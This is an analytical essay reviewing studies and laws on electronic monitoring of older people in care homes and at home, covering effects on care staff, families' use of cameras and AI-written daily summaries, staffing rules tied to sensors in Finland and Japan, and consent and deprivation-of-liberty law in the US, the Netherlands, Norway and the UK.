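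A person with dementia can often express their view of a device most clearly by taking it off or refusing to put it on. In the Norwegian study, a refusal was final. *Madalena Liougas and Alisa Grigorovich discuss use of location tracking tools* (2025) reports that some care home staff in Canada had no guidance on what to do when a resident refused a tracking bracelet that the family had consented to.

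## Staff and managers under the same sensors

At Conifer Gardens, an English dementia home, some residents wore fobs that showed where in the building they were. Staff carried pagers to receive alerts, and the system could also record where each pager went. Many other devices meant for residents also record staff. A sensor that detects a resident getting out of bed can also show how long someone took to come, and a camera above her bed films whoever washes her.

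Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Moving beyond ‘safety’ versus ‘autonomy’*, studied Conifer Gardens and two other homes in northern England (all three names are invented). In 2014 a researcher spent 175 hours observing daily life there and interviewed 24 staff, nine relatives and three residents.

At one of the other homes, Heather Grove, managers suspected night staff of sleeping on duty. They fitted bedroom doors with sensors that recorded when each door opened and how long it stayed open, and deliberately did not tell the night staff beforehand. One night carer eventually accepted the sensors because the managers were accountable for residents' safety, but she thought they should have told her.

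Elsewhere, staff suspected monitoring that their managers denied. Some night staff at Conifer Gardens called the fob system a "Big Brother tool for management", although its training manual warned against using it to discipline anyone. When the owner of the third home left an activity tracker for the manager to test, she at first thought he was "trying to track me down". These suspicions may have been wrong, but they were reasonable, because carers, like residents, can see the device without knowing who looks at the data.

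### Staff who came to like the cameras

For *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* (2023), Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson interviewed 16 staff at three homes in a small Swedish municipality, six months after the homes introduced cameras. About 50 people lived in the homes, most of them with cognitive impairment, and 44 had a camera in their room. At first some staff believed the cameras recorded all the time and filmed them at work, and they joked about having to do their hair before a shift.

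In fact, a carer had to open the picture on a computer, and after a few minutes she could extend the session by only 30 seconds. A logbook showed which staff had looked and when, so the system recorded carers' viewing more closely than their work in the room. Better preparation could have prevented much of the worry. The supplier had trained staff for two or three hours, months before the cameras worked, and some had missed it.

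Once the cameras worked, night staff liked them. Each usually worked alone in her department. When several bed alarms went off at once, she could see on camera that one came from a fallen blanket and another from a resident who was on her feet. A colleague in another department could check the cameras for her while she was busy.

*To Have One Extra Eye* (Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same views from 28 staff at a Swedish nursing home with 32 flats. The home's sensors show a resident as a coloured heat shape or a grey figure on carers' phones. Staff said they could sit with one resident without worrying about all the others. The researchers had expected staff to complain about being monitored, but participants said their early concerns had faded.

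These accounts probably make the systems look somewhat better than they are, because in both studies a manager helped arrange the interviews, and most of the carers in the second spoke in front of colleagues. But staff also had good reason to feel comfortable, since they were the ones holding the screen and they used it to do their own work.

### Workers in other people's homes

A carer in a private home usually works alone for a family that owns the camera. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) describes American workshops with 18 personal health aides, who work in clients' homes, and six certified nursing assistants, who work in care facilities. Each group met twice for about three hours to discuss an imaginary system of cameras, wearables, a voice assistant and an app. The organisers asked participants to list the system's good and bad consequences and then redesign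 it. The findings are therefore experienced carers' expectations rather than observed effects.

Aides wanted camera footage to back up their accounts of how clients treated them. One described clients who pinch and hit, and another said that families do not believe an aide who reports a rude client. But some of the same women expected viewers to misread the footage and blame them. One aide feared that carers would become "slaves to the camera". The aides' redesigns included a sign to show when the family was watching, a mute button, and dummy cameras that would make clients behave without recording anyone. Another aide wanted a record of her hours to support a request for a raise.

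Many also feared for their jobs. One aide asked what would disappear if the technology succeeded, then answered, "The caregiver!" The nursing assistants worried less, because their patients needed so much hands-on help.

The aides designed an ankle monitor, a leash and a body camera for their clients, and one approved of a system that would catch a client secretly eating chocolate. People who dislike being watched at work may still be willing to watch those in their care. All 18 aides were Pacific Islanders, so their views may reflect the experience of one community.

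*These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, including nannies and carers, about devices they had encountered. Some employers' cameras could detect movement or a baby crying. Workers feared that employers would judge their performance by how quickly they responded to alerts.

One woman described a camera turning towards her while she held a crying baby. She also found a previous worker's name stored in her employer's smart speaker, and wondered what it would keep about her. "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself", she said, which closely matches Foucault's account. But another worker, in a house with more than 20 cameras and a team of bodyguards, felt "100% secure".

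Several workers told He and colleagues that they could not refuse a heavily monitored job because they might lose their visa or be blacklisted by an agency. One said that agencies take 20% to 30% of the first month's pay and mostly listen to the employer. Contracts might refer only to "CCTV" or "security systems", without mentioning that the software could interpret behaviour. The researchers did not interview employers or agencies, or inspect the devices, and many of the examples come from childcare. The findings therefore apply best to live-in carers, and much less to nursing home staff with a manager and colleagues on site.

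### How records change care work

When a home sets targets for something it measures, staff have a reason to improve the measurement, whether or not care improves. A night carer told Hall and colleagues about another home where she had worked, which set time limits for answering alerts. If an alert sounded while staff were helping a resident, they would leave that resident, switch off the alert in the other room, and come back. The log recorded a quick response, even though staff had left the first resident partway through a task and the second was still waiting for help.

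The clinical lead at Conifer Gardens saw a similar problem with using location data as proof of care. Carers have to turn some residents in bed to prevent pressure sores. The system could show that a carer had entered the room, but not that she had turned the resident.

Response times are still useful. In the SafelyYou study, waits fell after staff began reviewing footage every week. A manager who knows that residents on one corridor always wait longest at six in the morning can add a carer there. Using the same times to judge individual carers is a problem because carers can improve them without helping anyone sooner.

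Alerts may also weaken carers' judgement, but the Swedish interviews give only limited support for this, since carers still used their judgement to decide how to respond. Emilsson and colleagues found that carers went straight to residents who fell easily and got up fast, but looked at the camera first for others. In Rönning and colleagues' study, staff who saw a certain resident go to the bathroom waited three or four minutes before going to check.

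The risk is greater over several years. Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026), in *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, asked staff about night monitoring and medicines that pharmacies pack by machine. Some nurses said they had become worse at recognising pills since they stopped sorting them themselves. Carers who rarely enter a bedroom at night could similarly lose practice at noticing that someone's breathing has changed. No study here tested this, and the comparison with pills may not hold, because carers still see residents all day.

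Footage can also mislead people who did not see what came before, such as a relative watching on a phone. One participant in Green and colleagues' workshops already got texts from families asking her not to handle their mother in a certain way. Another proposed a button for recording what she was doing, so that viewers would have her account as well as the footage. These were mostly fears about how people would use footage, and the workshops did not document a case of someone losing her job because viewers lacked context.

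A log also records who handled each alert. At the Swedish home with 32 flats, staff can see who received an alarm and who turned it off after a fall. One carer said "we can go directly to the source" and ask what happened. She found this reassuring, and it can help colleagues coordinate and learn from mistakes. But the person who held the phone is then questioned first, when the cause may be that two residents needed her at once.

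That system also created a new mistake that carers could be blamed for. They had to check in when they entered a flat and check out when they left, pausing at the door long enough for the system to register it. If a carer forgot to check out, the alarm in that flat stayed off. One carer suggested that the check-in should expire automatically. Until the supplier makes such a change, a resident could fall unnoticed because of poor design, and the log would make it look like the carer's fault.

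Home aides have fewer people to share the responsibility with. Green and colleagues point out that a nursing assistant who gets a worrying alert can pass it to a nurse, while an aide alone in a client's house may have to decide whether it matters. One aide had already taken the blame when a heated toilet in a facility burned a client, although she did not know how to operate it.

### The case for fewer night visits

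Staff told Emilsson and colleagues that before the cameras, they usually woke residents at least three times a night. Doors banged, and the alarm phones in carers' pockets rang with alerts about other residents. Tired residents were more anxious during the day, and sometimes got sedatives or sleeping pills. At the care home Rönning and colleagues studied, a manager recalled that an older floor alarm might bring staff into one resident's room ten times in an hour.

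Some residents told staff that they felt watched when carers came in. If this is right, regularly opening the door to check on residents does harm, and a silent check by camera can be kinder.

But the evidence for better sleep is weak. It comes from staff, whose own nights had also become easier, and neither Swedish study measured residents' sleep or how many pills they took. A camera check also misses things that a carer would notice. Some mornings, staff found a resident lying in faeces or vomit that had not shown up on the screen. Some residents need a carer to go in even when they are lying still.

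In *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations*, Richardson, Ehn and colleagues (2021) looked for studies that compared night monitoring with ordinary care. They found only five, all with a high or critical risk of bias. Two measured accidents or dangerous events and found no clear difference. Two looked at the workload of professional carers and found no evidence that it fell.

One of those studies followed 92 American nursing-home residents, whose mood improved slightly with monitoring. The improvement was associated with more direct care from staff, which suggests that residents benefited as much from extra time with carers as from the sensors.

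Two of the five studies were Norwegian evaluations. At Kastvollen, a care institution that used bed sensors for nine months, 75% of staff said their work had become more effective, and 95% reported some improvement in residents' quality of life. Only 20 employees took part, and each figure comes from a single survey question. In the Lister region, an evaluation of alarms in the homes of nine older people reported 15% lower care costs, mainly from fewer visits and less travel.

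The Swedish city of Gothenburg estimated a saving of 71,000 kronor a year per person from replacing nightly home visits with digital supervision. This saving is easier to believe than the claims about workload, since driving to someone's house at 3 am costs a lot. But Richardson and colleagues warn that more accidents could cancel it out.

### Fewer night staff

Finland has better data on staffing. Väisänen and colleagues compared 34 assisted living units that had night monitoring, such as motion detectors or sensor floors, with 18 that did not. Care workers recorded their tasks on paper forms for a week in spring 2024. In units with monitoring, each worker spent 45 more minutes per night shift on direct care (confidence interval 10 to 81 minutes). These units also had fewer staff at night, by about half a worker in a unit with 24 residents.

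Put together, these findings are less encouraging than the 45 minutes suggest. On average, a unit of that size had about 1.5 workers at night without monitoring and 1 with it. Suppose each worker without monitoring gives *m* minutes of direct care in a shift. The two units then provide the same total when

1.5 × *m* = 1 × (*m* + 45), so *m* = 90.

If workers without monitoring spend more than 90 minutes of an eight-hour night shift on direct care, which is less than a fifth of their time, residents in the monitored unit get less direct care in total. Direct care took up about half of all working time in the study, so although nights are presumably quieter, the total was probably lower with monitoring. The extra 45 minutes may partly reflect fewer people sharing the work.

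This does not show that residents were worse off. Those in monitored units seemed to need slightly less help, and some of the care they missed may have been visits that would only have woken them. The study was not randomised, and the researchers did not measure effects on residents. They warn that a unit needs enough people to help after a fall, whatever equipment it has. A lone carer lifting one resident off the floor cannot answer a second alert.

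Managers have a strong argument for monitoring when they cannot fill their night shifts, because one worker with a good sensor may be better than one without. That argument does not apply if a home could hire a second carer but chooses not to because it has sensors.

### Staffing rules tied to sensors

Some governments have written this choice into their rules. Finland requires at least 0.60 care workers per resident. Its government has introduced legislation that allows homes using technology that could replace care work to cut staffing by up to 0.04 workers per resident, but not below that minimum.

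In 2024 Japan relaxed its staffing rule for certain residential homes. According to the health ministry (MHLW), these homes normally need one care worker or nurse for every three residents who require care. Homes that use several technologies, including monitoring devices, and reorganise their work can apply to employ 0.9 staff per three residents instead. A home with 90 such residents could employ the equivalent of 27 full-time staff across all shifts instead of 30.

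The conditions are fairly strict. Homes must give staff proper breaks and training, check their devices regularly for faults, and keep checking in person on residents who need it. They also need people they can call in for an emergency, mainly staff who live nearby. This protects residents, but some carers may spend their nights off waiting to be called in.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's draft of the rule, *第233回介護給付費分科会でのご意見を踏まえた審議報告記載事項の見直し案*, also required a trial of at least three months. A committee that included care staff would examine safety, quality and workload, giving carers a formal voice that staff in the English and Swedish homes mostly lacked. The home could not later go below the staffing level it reported from the trial. But the home has to meet the normal staffing standard throughout the trial, so the trial cannot directly show how residents would fare below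 that standard.

Japan also pays homes to use the devices and submit data. Hiroshima Prefecture's *介護ロボットやICT等のテクノロジーの活用促進* sets out two monthly bonuses that began in 2024. A home with at least one technology, such as a monitoring device, can earn 10 payment units, and a home with several gets 100 if its data confirm that its work has improved. The requirement to show results is sensible, but it also gives managers a financial reason to collect favourable figures.

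Japan's Digital Agency publishes staffing ratios as one indicator of how far care homes have improved their productivity, and a home does better on it when each carer looks after more residents. Yet *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which draws on surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes between 2020 and 2024, found that homes with more staff per resident reported fewer ulcers. It found no link between staffing and the use of restraints. Better-staffed homes may also differ in other ways, which might explain the result, but a government that rewards lower staffing should at least publish the number of ulcers alongside the staffing ratios.

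So far, few Japanese homes seem to have used sensors to cut night staff. But some homes in MHLW's 2025 survey had stopped regular rounds even for residents who need visits at night. Unless those homes have another way of making sure someone visits these residents, they may be falling short of what the relaxed staffing rule would require.

Managers do not control all of this. At Conifer Gardens, the parent company's contracts limited what the home could buy. The deputy manager could order an approved £80 pressure mat without question, but needed a full business case for a £150 product that was not on the approved list, even if it suited a resident better. The Swedish managers had to rely on a supplier that offered no support at night, when staff most needed the cameras.

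### Who benefits from the records

The clearest documented case of a log settling a dispute comes from Conifer Gardens. Someone alleged that an alert had gone unanswered for 20 minutes, but the deputy manager checked the log and found that staff had answered it within four. This protected the home, and probably the carers too. However, the log didn't prove that anyone had stayed to help, because staff can answer an alert and then leave.

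Staff at Heather Grove pointed out its door sensors to prospective families as a selling point, and the deputy manager said she could show worried relatives when carers had checked on a resident. A family might well find this reassuring, but the home has much less reason to share the records when they show that nobody had checked.

None of these interview studies describes an inspector using sensor logs to judge a home, or an employer dismissing a carer because of them. The studies may have missed such dismissals, since a carer who has lost her job is unlikely to take part in a study at her old workplace. Outside this research, footage has led to suspensions and prosecutions for abuse, as at Muckamore.

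The worst consequence that a worker reported in these studies was physical violence. A live-in nanny told He and colleagues that in an earlier job, her employer saw on camera that a colleague was using her phone, and slapped the colleague. When the employer later demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once. This is one person's account of an abusive household and is weak evidence about typical care homes, but it shows how a camera can strengthen an employer whom a worker already has reason to fear.

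Carers could use the same records to prove, for instance, that a client hit them or that one person had to answer 40 alerts in a night. The aides in Green and colleagues' workshops hoped the records would help them in this way, but none of the studies describes a carer who used them to win a dispute or a pay rise. A carer who wanted to try would usually have to ask her employer for the records.

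## Families: surveys and studies of monitoring at home

Relatives can use a camera or an app to check on a care provider, the older person, or both. The Adelaide daughter's hidden camera gave her power over a nursing home that might otherwise have dismissed her suspicions. Relatives can also put pressure on paid carers in private homes. In Green and colleagues' workshops, one aide wanted the system to remind carers who neglect their duties before alerting the family.

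Most studies of families concern older people who live at home, often with no institution involved. There, the information from monitoring mainly gives relatives more influence over the older person, who may or may not welcome that influence.

### What mothers and their children wanted

*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) reports interviews with 18 women in and around a mid-sized American city and with 10 of their adult children. The women were 77 on average, lived alone and received Meals on Wheels. Two thirds were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, which pays for monitoring in some states.

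Berridge interviewed mothers and children separately. She described a location tracker, a set of activity sensors and a web camera that runs day and night. She asked what a fictional woman called Theresa would think of each one, then asked about the mother herself. The table shows how many in the ten pairs were open to each device, now or later.

| Device | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
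| Location tracker | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed, the child liked the device and the mother did not. Both generations described privacy similarly, as doing what you please without anyone watching, but they disagreed about how much a device would reduce it. Three children who were already considering a camera said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly opposed one, mainly because of privacy.

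One mother feared that a camera would catch her taking something from the fridge that she was not supposed to eat. Most of the mothers were concerned about the privacy of romantic relationships, and one pointed out that a family might disapprove if an older woman loved another woman. Better design cannot easily keep such things private, because a daughter may want the camera in order to see whether her mother is keeping to her diet.

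Nine of the ten children were also confident that they could persuade their mother to accept monitoring, and one said "I could get her to do anything I wanted". All ten doubted that their mother would understand the devices, and seven thought it unimportant that she understand them fully. However, every mother correctly explained all three devices after hearing a short description.

The sample was small, mostly white and from one area, and nobody in it had lived with the devices. Meals on Wheels had also left out women who seemed to have dementia, so the children's doubts may be more justified in other families. Some mothers wanted their children to know their location if somebody attacked them, but did not want their children checking on them all the time.

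### What larger surveys add

A much larger American survey found a smaller difference in the same direction. In March 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 1,000 people aged 55 and over and 1,005 people who help an older adult. *Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026) reports how they rated four hypothetical products.

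Older people were least comfortable with an AI companion that chats with them and lets relatives look in through the camera on their television. Of the older people, 28.5% would be comfortable using it, compared with 43.9% of caregivers. Both groups were more comfortable with a pill dispenser that alerts caregivers to missed doses (45.0% of older people and 53.6% of caregivers). *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation*, a survey about devices that detect emotions, also found caregivers only somewhat more favourable than the people who might use them.

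Wrigley draws stronger conclusions about consent than the survey supports. It reports that about 79% of older adults reject the idea of a caregiver consenting on their behalf, but the published questionnaire instead asks whether a caregiver has ever done so. The 79% may be the people who answered no.

The report also says that 74.6% of caregivers had never known the older person to want to reverse a decision about monitoring, and interprets this as a likely sign of a permanent loss of control. But the question was about data sharing on any device or app, and people might not have asked for a reversal because they were content or because they did not know they could.

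Among caregivers, 65% had at least some of the older person's logins, and 20% had all of them. A son with his mother's passwords can, without asking her, accept a device's terms or add his sister to the list of people who get alerts. Among older people, 69% said they shared no logins with helpers, which Wrigley treats as a paradox. But the caregivers and older people were not matched by family, and many of the older respondents, whose average age was 68, may not have needed much help.

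### One mother, one son and a daily summary

People may also misjudge how they will feel about sharing information until somebody they know starts reading it. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) first showed 12 relatives and two older women AI-written summaries of a stranger's days, based on sensor data. The relatives liked the summaries, and most wanted more detail. Neither older woman saw anything she would mind sharing, and one said, "I'm an open book". The researchers decided that sample summaries were unlikely to reveal real privacy concerns, so they tried the system for three months with one mother and her son.

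The mother was 81, healthy and independent, and lived alone with her dog in a retirement community. Her only child, a son, lived 20 minutes away and usually phoned on Sundays. She wore a smartwatch, and the researchers fitted 33 sensors in her flat, on things like doors, drawers and the fridge. Every day a language model turned the readings into a short summary of how she had been. She had about an hour to delete sentences, or the whole summary, before it went to her son. If she did nothing, he received all of it. He could not tell whether she had removed anything.

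The system delivered 90 summaries in 93 days. The mother looked at the page on 95.6% of those 90 days and her son on 90.0%. She deleted ten sentences in total, on three days.

The summary of 3 June described her as having "remained mostly sedentary" the day before, with some light activity around the home, probably preparing food in the kitchen. It also described her night's sleep and more activity in the kitchen that morning. She told the researchers that the summaries were inaccurate, but she could not find a mistake in this one when they went through it with her. The overall impression bothered her, because it "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". In fact she had walked the dog and done other things outside the flat.

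This happened because the model had much more data about her time in the kitchen than about her walks. Several sensors covered the kitchen, so each snack produced plenty of data. When she went out, the system had only a sensor near the front door and the step count from her watch, which also counted steps indoors. Checking each sentence against the data would not have caught the problem, because the sentences were true but left out her walks. She knew how she had spent the day, but she worried that her son would think she never went out.

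The researchers told the model to mention when she left the flat, and gave it her average readings and usual routine. This helped but also caused a new error. She normally napped in the early afternoon, and one day the summary included a nap when she had been at the doctor's. She sent her son a correction, and suggested that the summary should just say "mom woke up the a.m. Alive!" He thought she was joking. She told the researchers that the errors annoyed her, and that her son had never really said whether he found the summaries useful.

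They also misread each other about her heart readings. He had asked for more detail, so the researchers had the model point out unusual readings. She feared this would alarm him, and later deleted a sentence about a spike. But he was not alarmed. When one summary noted a low heart rate at four in the morning, he assumed she had been asleep.

This mother had far more control than most people who are monitored. She saw each summary first, could delete parts of it or add a message, and could complain to the people who wrote the model's instructions. Her son also believed her about the nap, which is slight evidence against the prediction that records displace testimony. But she kept this control by reading a report about herself almost every morning and correcting it. A woman with dementia might not remember whether she had napped, and her son would have only the summary.

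A study of one mother and son can show that true sentences may mislead, but not how often they do. Li and colleagues deliberately started with a family in which little was at stake, so the study cannot show what a more anxious son would have done with the same summaries. The high engagement is also hard to generalise, because the researchers paid the participants and interviewed them regularly, and the son said he checked every day partly to give useful feedback. A researcher screened the first 80 summaries, which a family buying a commercial product should not expect. Still, both mother and son asked to keep the summaries when the study ended, so they evidently found them worth having.

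### What companies sell to adult children

Similar summaries are already on sale. LiveNews.co.nz's *Hello Ello launches with AI care camera* (2026), a press release from a Singapore company, advertises a camera for S$89 plus S$29.90 a month. The software is meant to detect falls, wandering and signs of distress and to alert relatives within 60 seconds. Relatives also get a summary every evening, can watch live, and can ask the app questions such as "Has Mum been up today?"

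The company describes its main customers as adults in their 40s to 60s with parents in their 80s and 90s. It promises that only invited relatives and caregivers can see the alerts and summaries. The announcement does not mention any way for parents to correct a summary or to read it before their children do. The camera resembles the invented companion in the YouGov survey, the product that older people were least comfortable with. However, the press release cannot show how customers' parents feel about the camera or how well it works.

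Other products monitor sound. *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026) summarises the account of Steven Blum, a writer who monitors his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away with Sensi. This AI device picks up coughs, toilet flushes and snippets of private conversation. Blum asked for his father's consent, but wondered whether a man of that age could really understand what he was agreeing to.

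It is unclear how many families use such devices. NORC's *Caregiving in the Digital Age* (2026), a small American survey, found that 48% of unpaid caregivers use some technology for care. But the most common kind was medication tools such as reminders, and some of these caregivers were looking after children.

### What relatives do with the information

Monitoring can let an older person stay at home when their family would otherwise be too worried to allow it. Wherton and colleagues describe a father who refused home care but could keep living alone with sensors. Relatives who live far away can find out about a fall the same day instead of on the next visit, and those who suspect that a carer is neglecting their mother can look for evidence. Without a sensor, a daughter who cannot move closer or give up her job may know very little about how her parent is doing.

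The same information makes it easier to overrule someone. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) draws on 208 hours of observation of ten people with dementia and ten caregivers in the English telecare trial. One man, called William Anansi in the paper, had a GPS tracker that his daughter hoped would let him go out whenever he liked. One day, without telling her, he went to a nearby market for his favourite Caribbean food. The tracking company's call centre located him, and she rang for ten minutes until he answered. He said he had eaten lunch, but she told him to come home, and he did.

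She had good reason to worry until he picked up the phone. By then she knew he was safe, in a place he often went to, but she still called him back from there. The tracker had not changed how much risk she was willing to accept.

In another family, a woman with severe dementia tore out the cable of her bed sensor. Her son bought a CCTV system and watched the downstairs rooms, where she lived, on monitors upstairs. She may not have meant to refuse monitoring, but if she did, she ended up with a more intrusive form of it.

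Older participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* also worried that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving home, and they wanted to be able to turn the monitoring off. The telecare trial gives this fear some support, since more people with the full package moved into care because of safety worries, although the numbers were very small.

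Family members do not always agree. When Blum's relatives began to worry that his father would fall, Blum defended his father's choice to stay at home. Two siblings could watch the same clip of their father gripping the banister and disagree about whether he is managing or needs to move. If only one of them has the app, that sibling also controls what the other learns from it.

Relatives may also have a financial interest in choosing a camera, because paid carers and care homes can use up an inheritance and a camera costs little. A son may sincerely believe that his mother is safe with a camera and also stand to gain if she does without a carer. None of these studies asked relatives about their financial interests, so they don't show how often this affects decisions.

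Relatives do not always enjoy having this power. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had put a camera in his mother's room said he felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes. Another caregiver complained that a camera meant to stop his father from getting lost also recorded the rest of the family in their living room.

### Watching with agreement and watching instead of visiting

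A mother may agree to a sensor assuming that her children will visit as often as before. If they then visit less, she has still agreed to the monitoring, but nobody asked her about losing the visits. Conversely, a son can install a camera against his mother's wishes and still visit every day.

Lariviere and colleagues studied the family of Arthur Clyde, who had dementia and lived alone. His son Mark and daughter-in-law worked from an office in his front room on weekdays, and Mark also used to come on at least one day of the weekend to see whether his father had heated and eaten his meals. After Arthur got a falls detector, Mark visited less often and instead phoned on Saturdays and Sundays to ask about the meals.

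A falls detector does not show whether someone has eaten, and a man with dementia may say he has when he has not. But Arthur still had company five days a week, and a son who gets some weekends off may be able to keep caring for longer.

Visits also let relatives check whether the device is right. Lauren Smith lived in a different county from her father and had "peace of mind" because her app showed him moving about his bungalow. The researcher who visited them rarely saw her father leave his chair. On one visit, the researcher saw the dog jump onto the couch in front of the sensor and asked Lauren whether she might have been monitoring the dog.

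Wherton and colleagues interviewed people in three English council areas, who said that sensors reassured families and reduced the need for visits by relatives and paid carers. But the researchers spoke to 16 family carers and only three of the people with sensors, so they heard little about whether those people missed the visits. In one area, with more than 600 sensor devices in use, the supplier dealt with urgent alerts, and relatives and friends were expected to follow the daily activity data themselves. This gives families more information but no obvious new power over the council, and they take on work that the council would otherwise have to pay for.

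The mother and son in Li and colleagues' study kept phoning and emailing each other. The summaries gave him new things to talk about, such as events at her retirement community. But he had rarely visited before the study, so monitoring could not have reduced his visits by much.

These studies show that monitoring replaces visits in some families, but not how often this happens. None counted visits before and after the devices arrived and compared the change with that in families without devices. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by asking relatives to keep a diary of their visits, and asking the older person whether she would like more visits.

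## Legal limits on monitoring people in care

In the United States, whether a daughter can put a camera in her mother's nursing-home room depends on the state the home is in. European law covers relatives' cameras less than it covers what a care provider can do to someone who objects or cannot consent. Most of these rules are older than AI monitoring, so lawyers have to apply terms like "supervision" and "restraint" to radar sensors and trackers.

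### Who can agree to a camera

In 2001, Texas passed the first state law allowing cameras in residents' rooms. By February 2025, 19 states had such a law, and 17 of those laws also covered assisted living, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Electronic Monitoring Devices in Long-term Care Facilities* (2025). Two months later a KFF Health News column put the total at roughly 20. California and Maryland had only guidelines, and New Jersey and Wisconsin lent cameras to worried families.

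Illinois has since extended its law to assisted living and shared housing, according to WAND-TV's *Gov. Pritzker signs new law expanding optional use of cameras*. Arizona nearly gave residents a right to a camera in 2026, but the bill did not pass, according to Hoodline's *Nursing Home Cameras Snubbed Again at Arizona Capitol* (2026). The legislature instead passed a weaker bill that requires homes to tell the state health department whether they let residents install cameras, and requires the department to publish the answers, according to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives (2026). Families can use the answers to avoid homes that ban cameras, if another home nearby has a bed.

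Under a Florida bill that House staff analysed in 2025, a resident or her representative could install a video camera or an audio recorder at her own expense and withdraw consent at any time by saying so. The home could post a notice at the door. Only the resident, her representative and the police could watch the recordings without further permission, and anyone else who tampered with the device could go to prison for up to a year. The staff noted that most other states with such laws require similar consent forms and door notices.

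If she shared a room, her roommate would also have to consent, and could insist that the camera point away from her own bed. This matters because 84% of nursing-home beds in Florida are in shared rooms. If the roommate refused, the home would have to make a reasonable attempt to move one of them, which would not help if every other room were full.

Under the Florida bill, a home that turned away, discharged or otherwise punished a resident for having a camera would have faced a $500 fine for each violation. That might not deter a manager who wanted a troublesome family to leave. The Florida House of Representatives analysis does not cover how often other states have imposed such fines. The bill would also have made residents sign a release of the home's liability for privacy breaches involving the camera. The state's health care agency objected that this violated the rights of people in assisted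 living.

Consent is hardest to settle when a resident cannot decide for herself. In 2019 Levy, Kilgour and Berridge warned that cameras meant to protect residents create new privacy risks for them, their roommates and care workers, and that many residents have dementia and cannot consent. In a 2020 fact sheet, the US National Center on Elder Abuse (NCEA) adds that a camera may record a resident's confidential conversations with her doctor.

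States differ on how easily a relative can consent to monitoring on a resident's behalf. Virginia Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring in resident rooms* lets a legal representative sign only if the resident has been legally deemed incompetent, so a son cannot sign just because his mother has become forgetful. In Minnesota and Illinois, a representative cannot consent if the resident has refused, and a resident can refuse with a gesture as well as in words. That is a good rule for people with dementia, who can often show that they dislike something long after they can no longer explain why.

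These laws deal with cameras that residents and families bring in, so they mostly do not apply to a home's own sensors. Arizona's definition covers only fixed devices that capture or transmit sound or video (Arizona Legislature, 2026). This excludes GPS bracelets, which are not fixed, and bed mats, which record neither sound nor video. The Florida analysis does not mention software that interprets the footage, although a roommate might accept a camera that the resident's daughter checks once a week and refuse one that analyses every movement.

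English families have no such statutory right. A care home can refuse a camera, though it should consider each request on its merits. Nobody else can consent for a resident who has the capacity to decide. If the resident lacks capacity, the home needs a best-interests decision. If the camera would film the resident being washed or using the toilet, that decision may not be enough, and the case may have to go to the Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack capacity.

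### When monitoring counts as coercion

The Dutch Care and Coercion Act, in force since 2020, covers people with dementia or an intellectual disability. Supervision is one of the kinds of care it treats as involuntary if the resident resists or if nobody entitled to consent has agreed. Staff can then use a camera or bed sensor only to prevent serious harm, and only if nothing less intrusive would work. They have to consult a colleague from another discipline, write the measure into the care plan with an end date, and bring in someone from outside the team if they want to keep extending it. The health inspectorate oversees compliance, and residents can complain to an independent committee.

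A resident who lacks capacity and does not resist gets less protection from monitoring. If her representative agrees to a camera, the Act treats it as ordinary care. Restrictions on her movement must go through the full procedure even if she does not resist. A home would therefore need that procedure for a bracelet that keeps the exit locked, but perhaps not for a camera that films her all night. Her protection also depends greatly on whether staff recognise resistance.

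A specific rule in Norway lets health and care services use locating devices and alarms for an adult who lacks capacity if this is necessary to prevent or limit a risk of harm and is in her interest. They must consider whether the device is proportionate to the risk, whether it is the least restrictive option, and whether she would probably have agreed to it. If she resists, they must meet the stricter conditions for compulsory care.

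This is a sensible test for deciding whether someone should wear a tracker, but it does not cover who may look at the map or what staff do when the wearer reaches the gate.

### The UK Supreme Court abandons the "acid test"

In the UK, a broad definition of detention used to be the most important protection for people in care who cannot consent. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights says that nobody may be deprived of liberty without a legal procedure and access to a court. In Cheshire West (2014), the Supreme Court held that people who lacked capacity were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave, even if they were happy where they lived.

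A resident monitored by sensors day and night behind a locked front door fitted this "acid test" fairly well, and was then entitled to a formal assessment, a representative and a court review. Many other people were entitled to the same safeguards, and referrals under the main scheme for hospitals and care homes rose from 13,700 in the year before the judgment to 332,455 in 2023/24 (Souresh and Cairns, 2026, *A new era for detention in care*).

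On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*. The court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) describes the new approach, which has no single test. Assessors must look at the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff carry them out. They may also consider why the restrictions exist and how normal the setting is. In borderline cases, they should compare the situation with imprisonment in a cell. Continuous supervision is still relevant, but only as one factor among several.

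A person who lacks capacity under domestic law can now give "valid consent" to confinement. She needs only enough awareness of her living arrangements to know and communicate whether she is happy with them. If her feelings are in serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

Much of what happens in an ordinary dementia home now probably falls outside Article 5. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026), a summary of the ruling, notes that the court described locking a care home's doors to stop vulnerable residents wandering into the street as a "fairly limited" restriction. The court also held that someone too profoundly disabled to conceive of leaving is not being deprived of anything.

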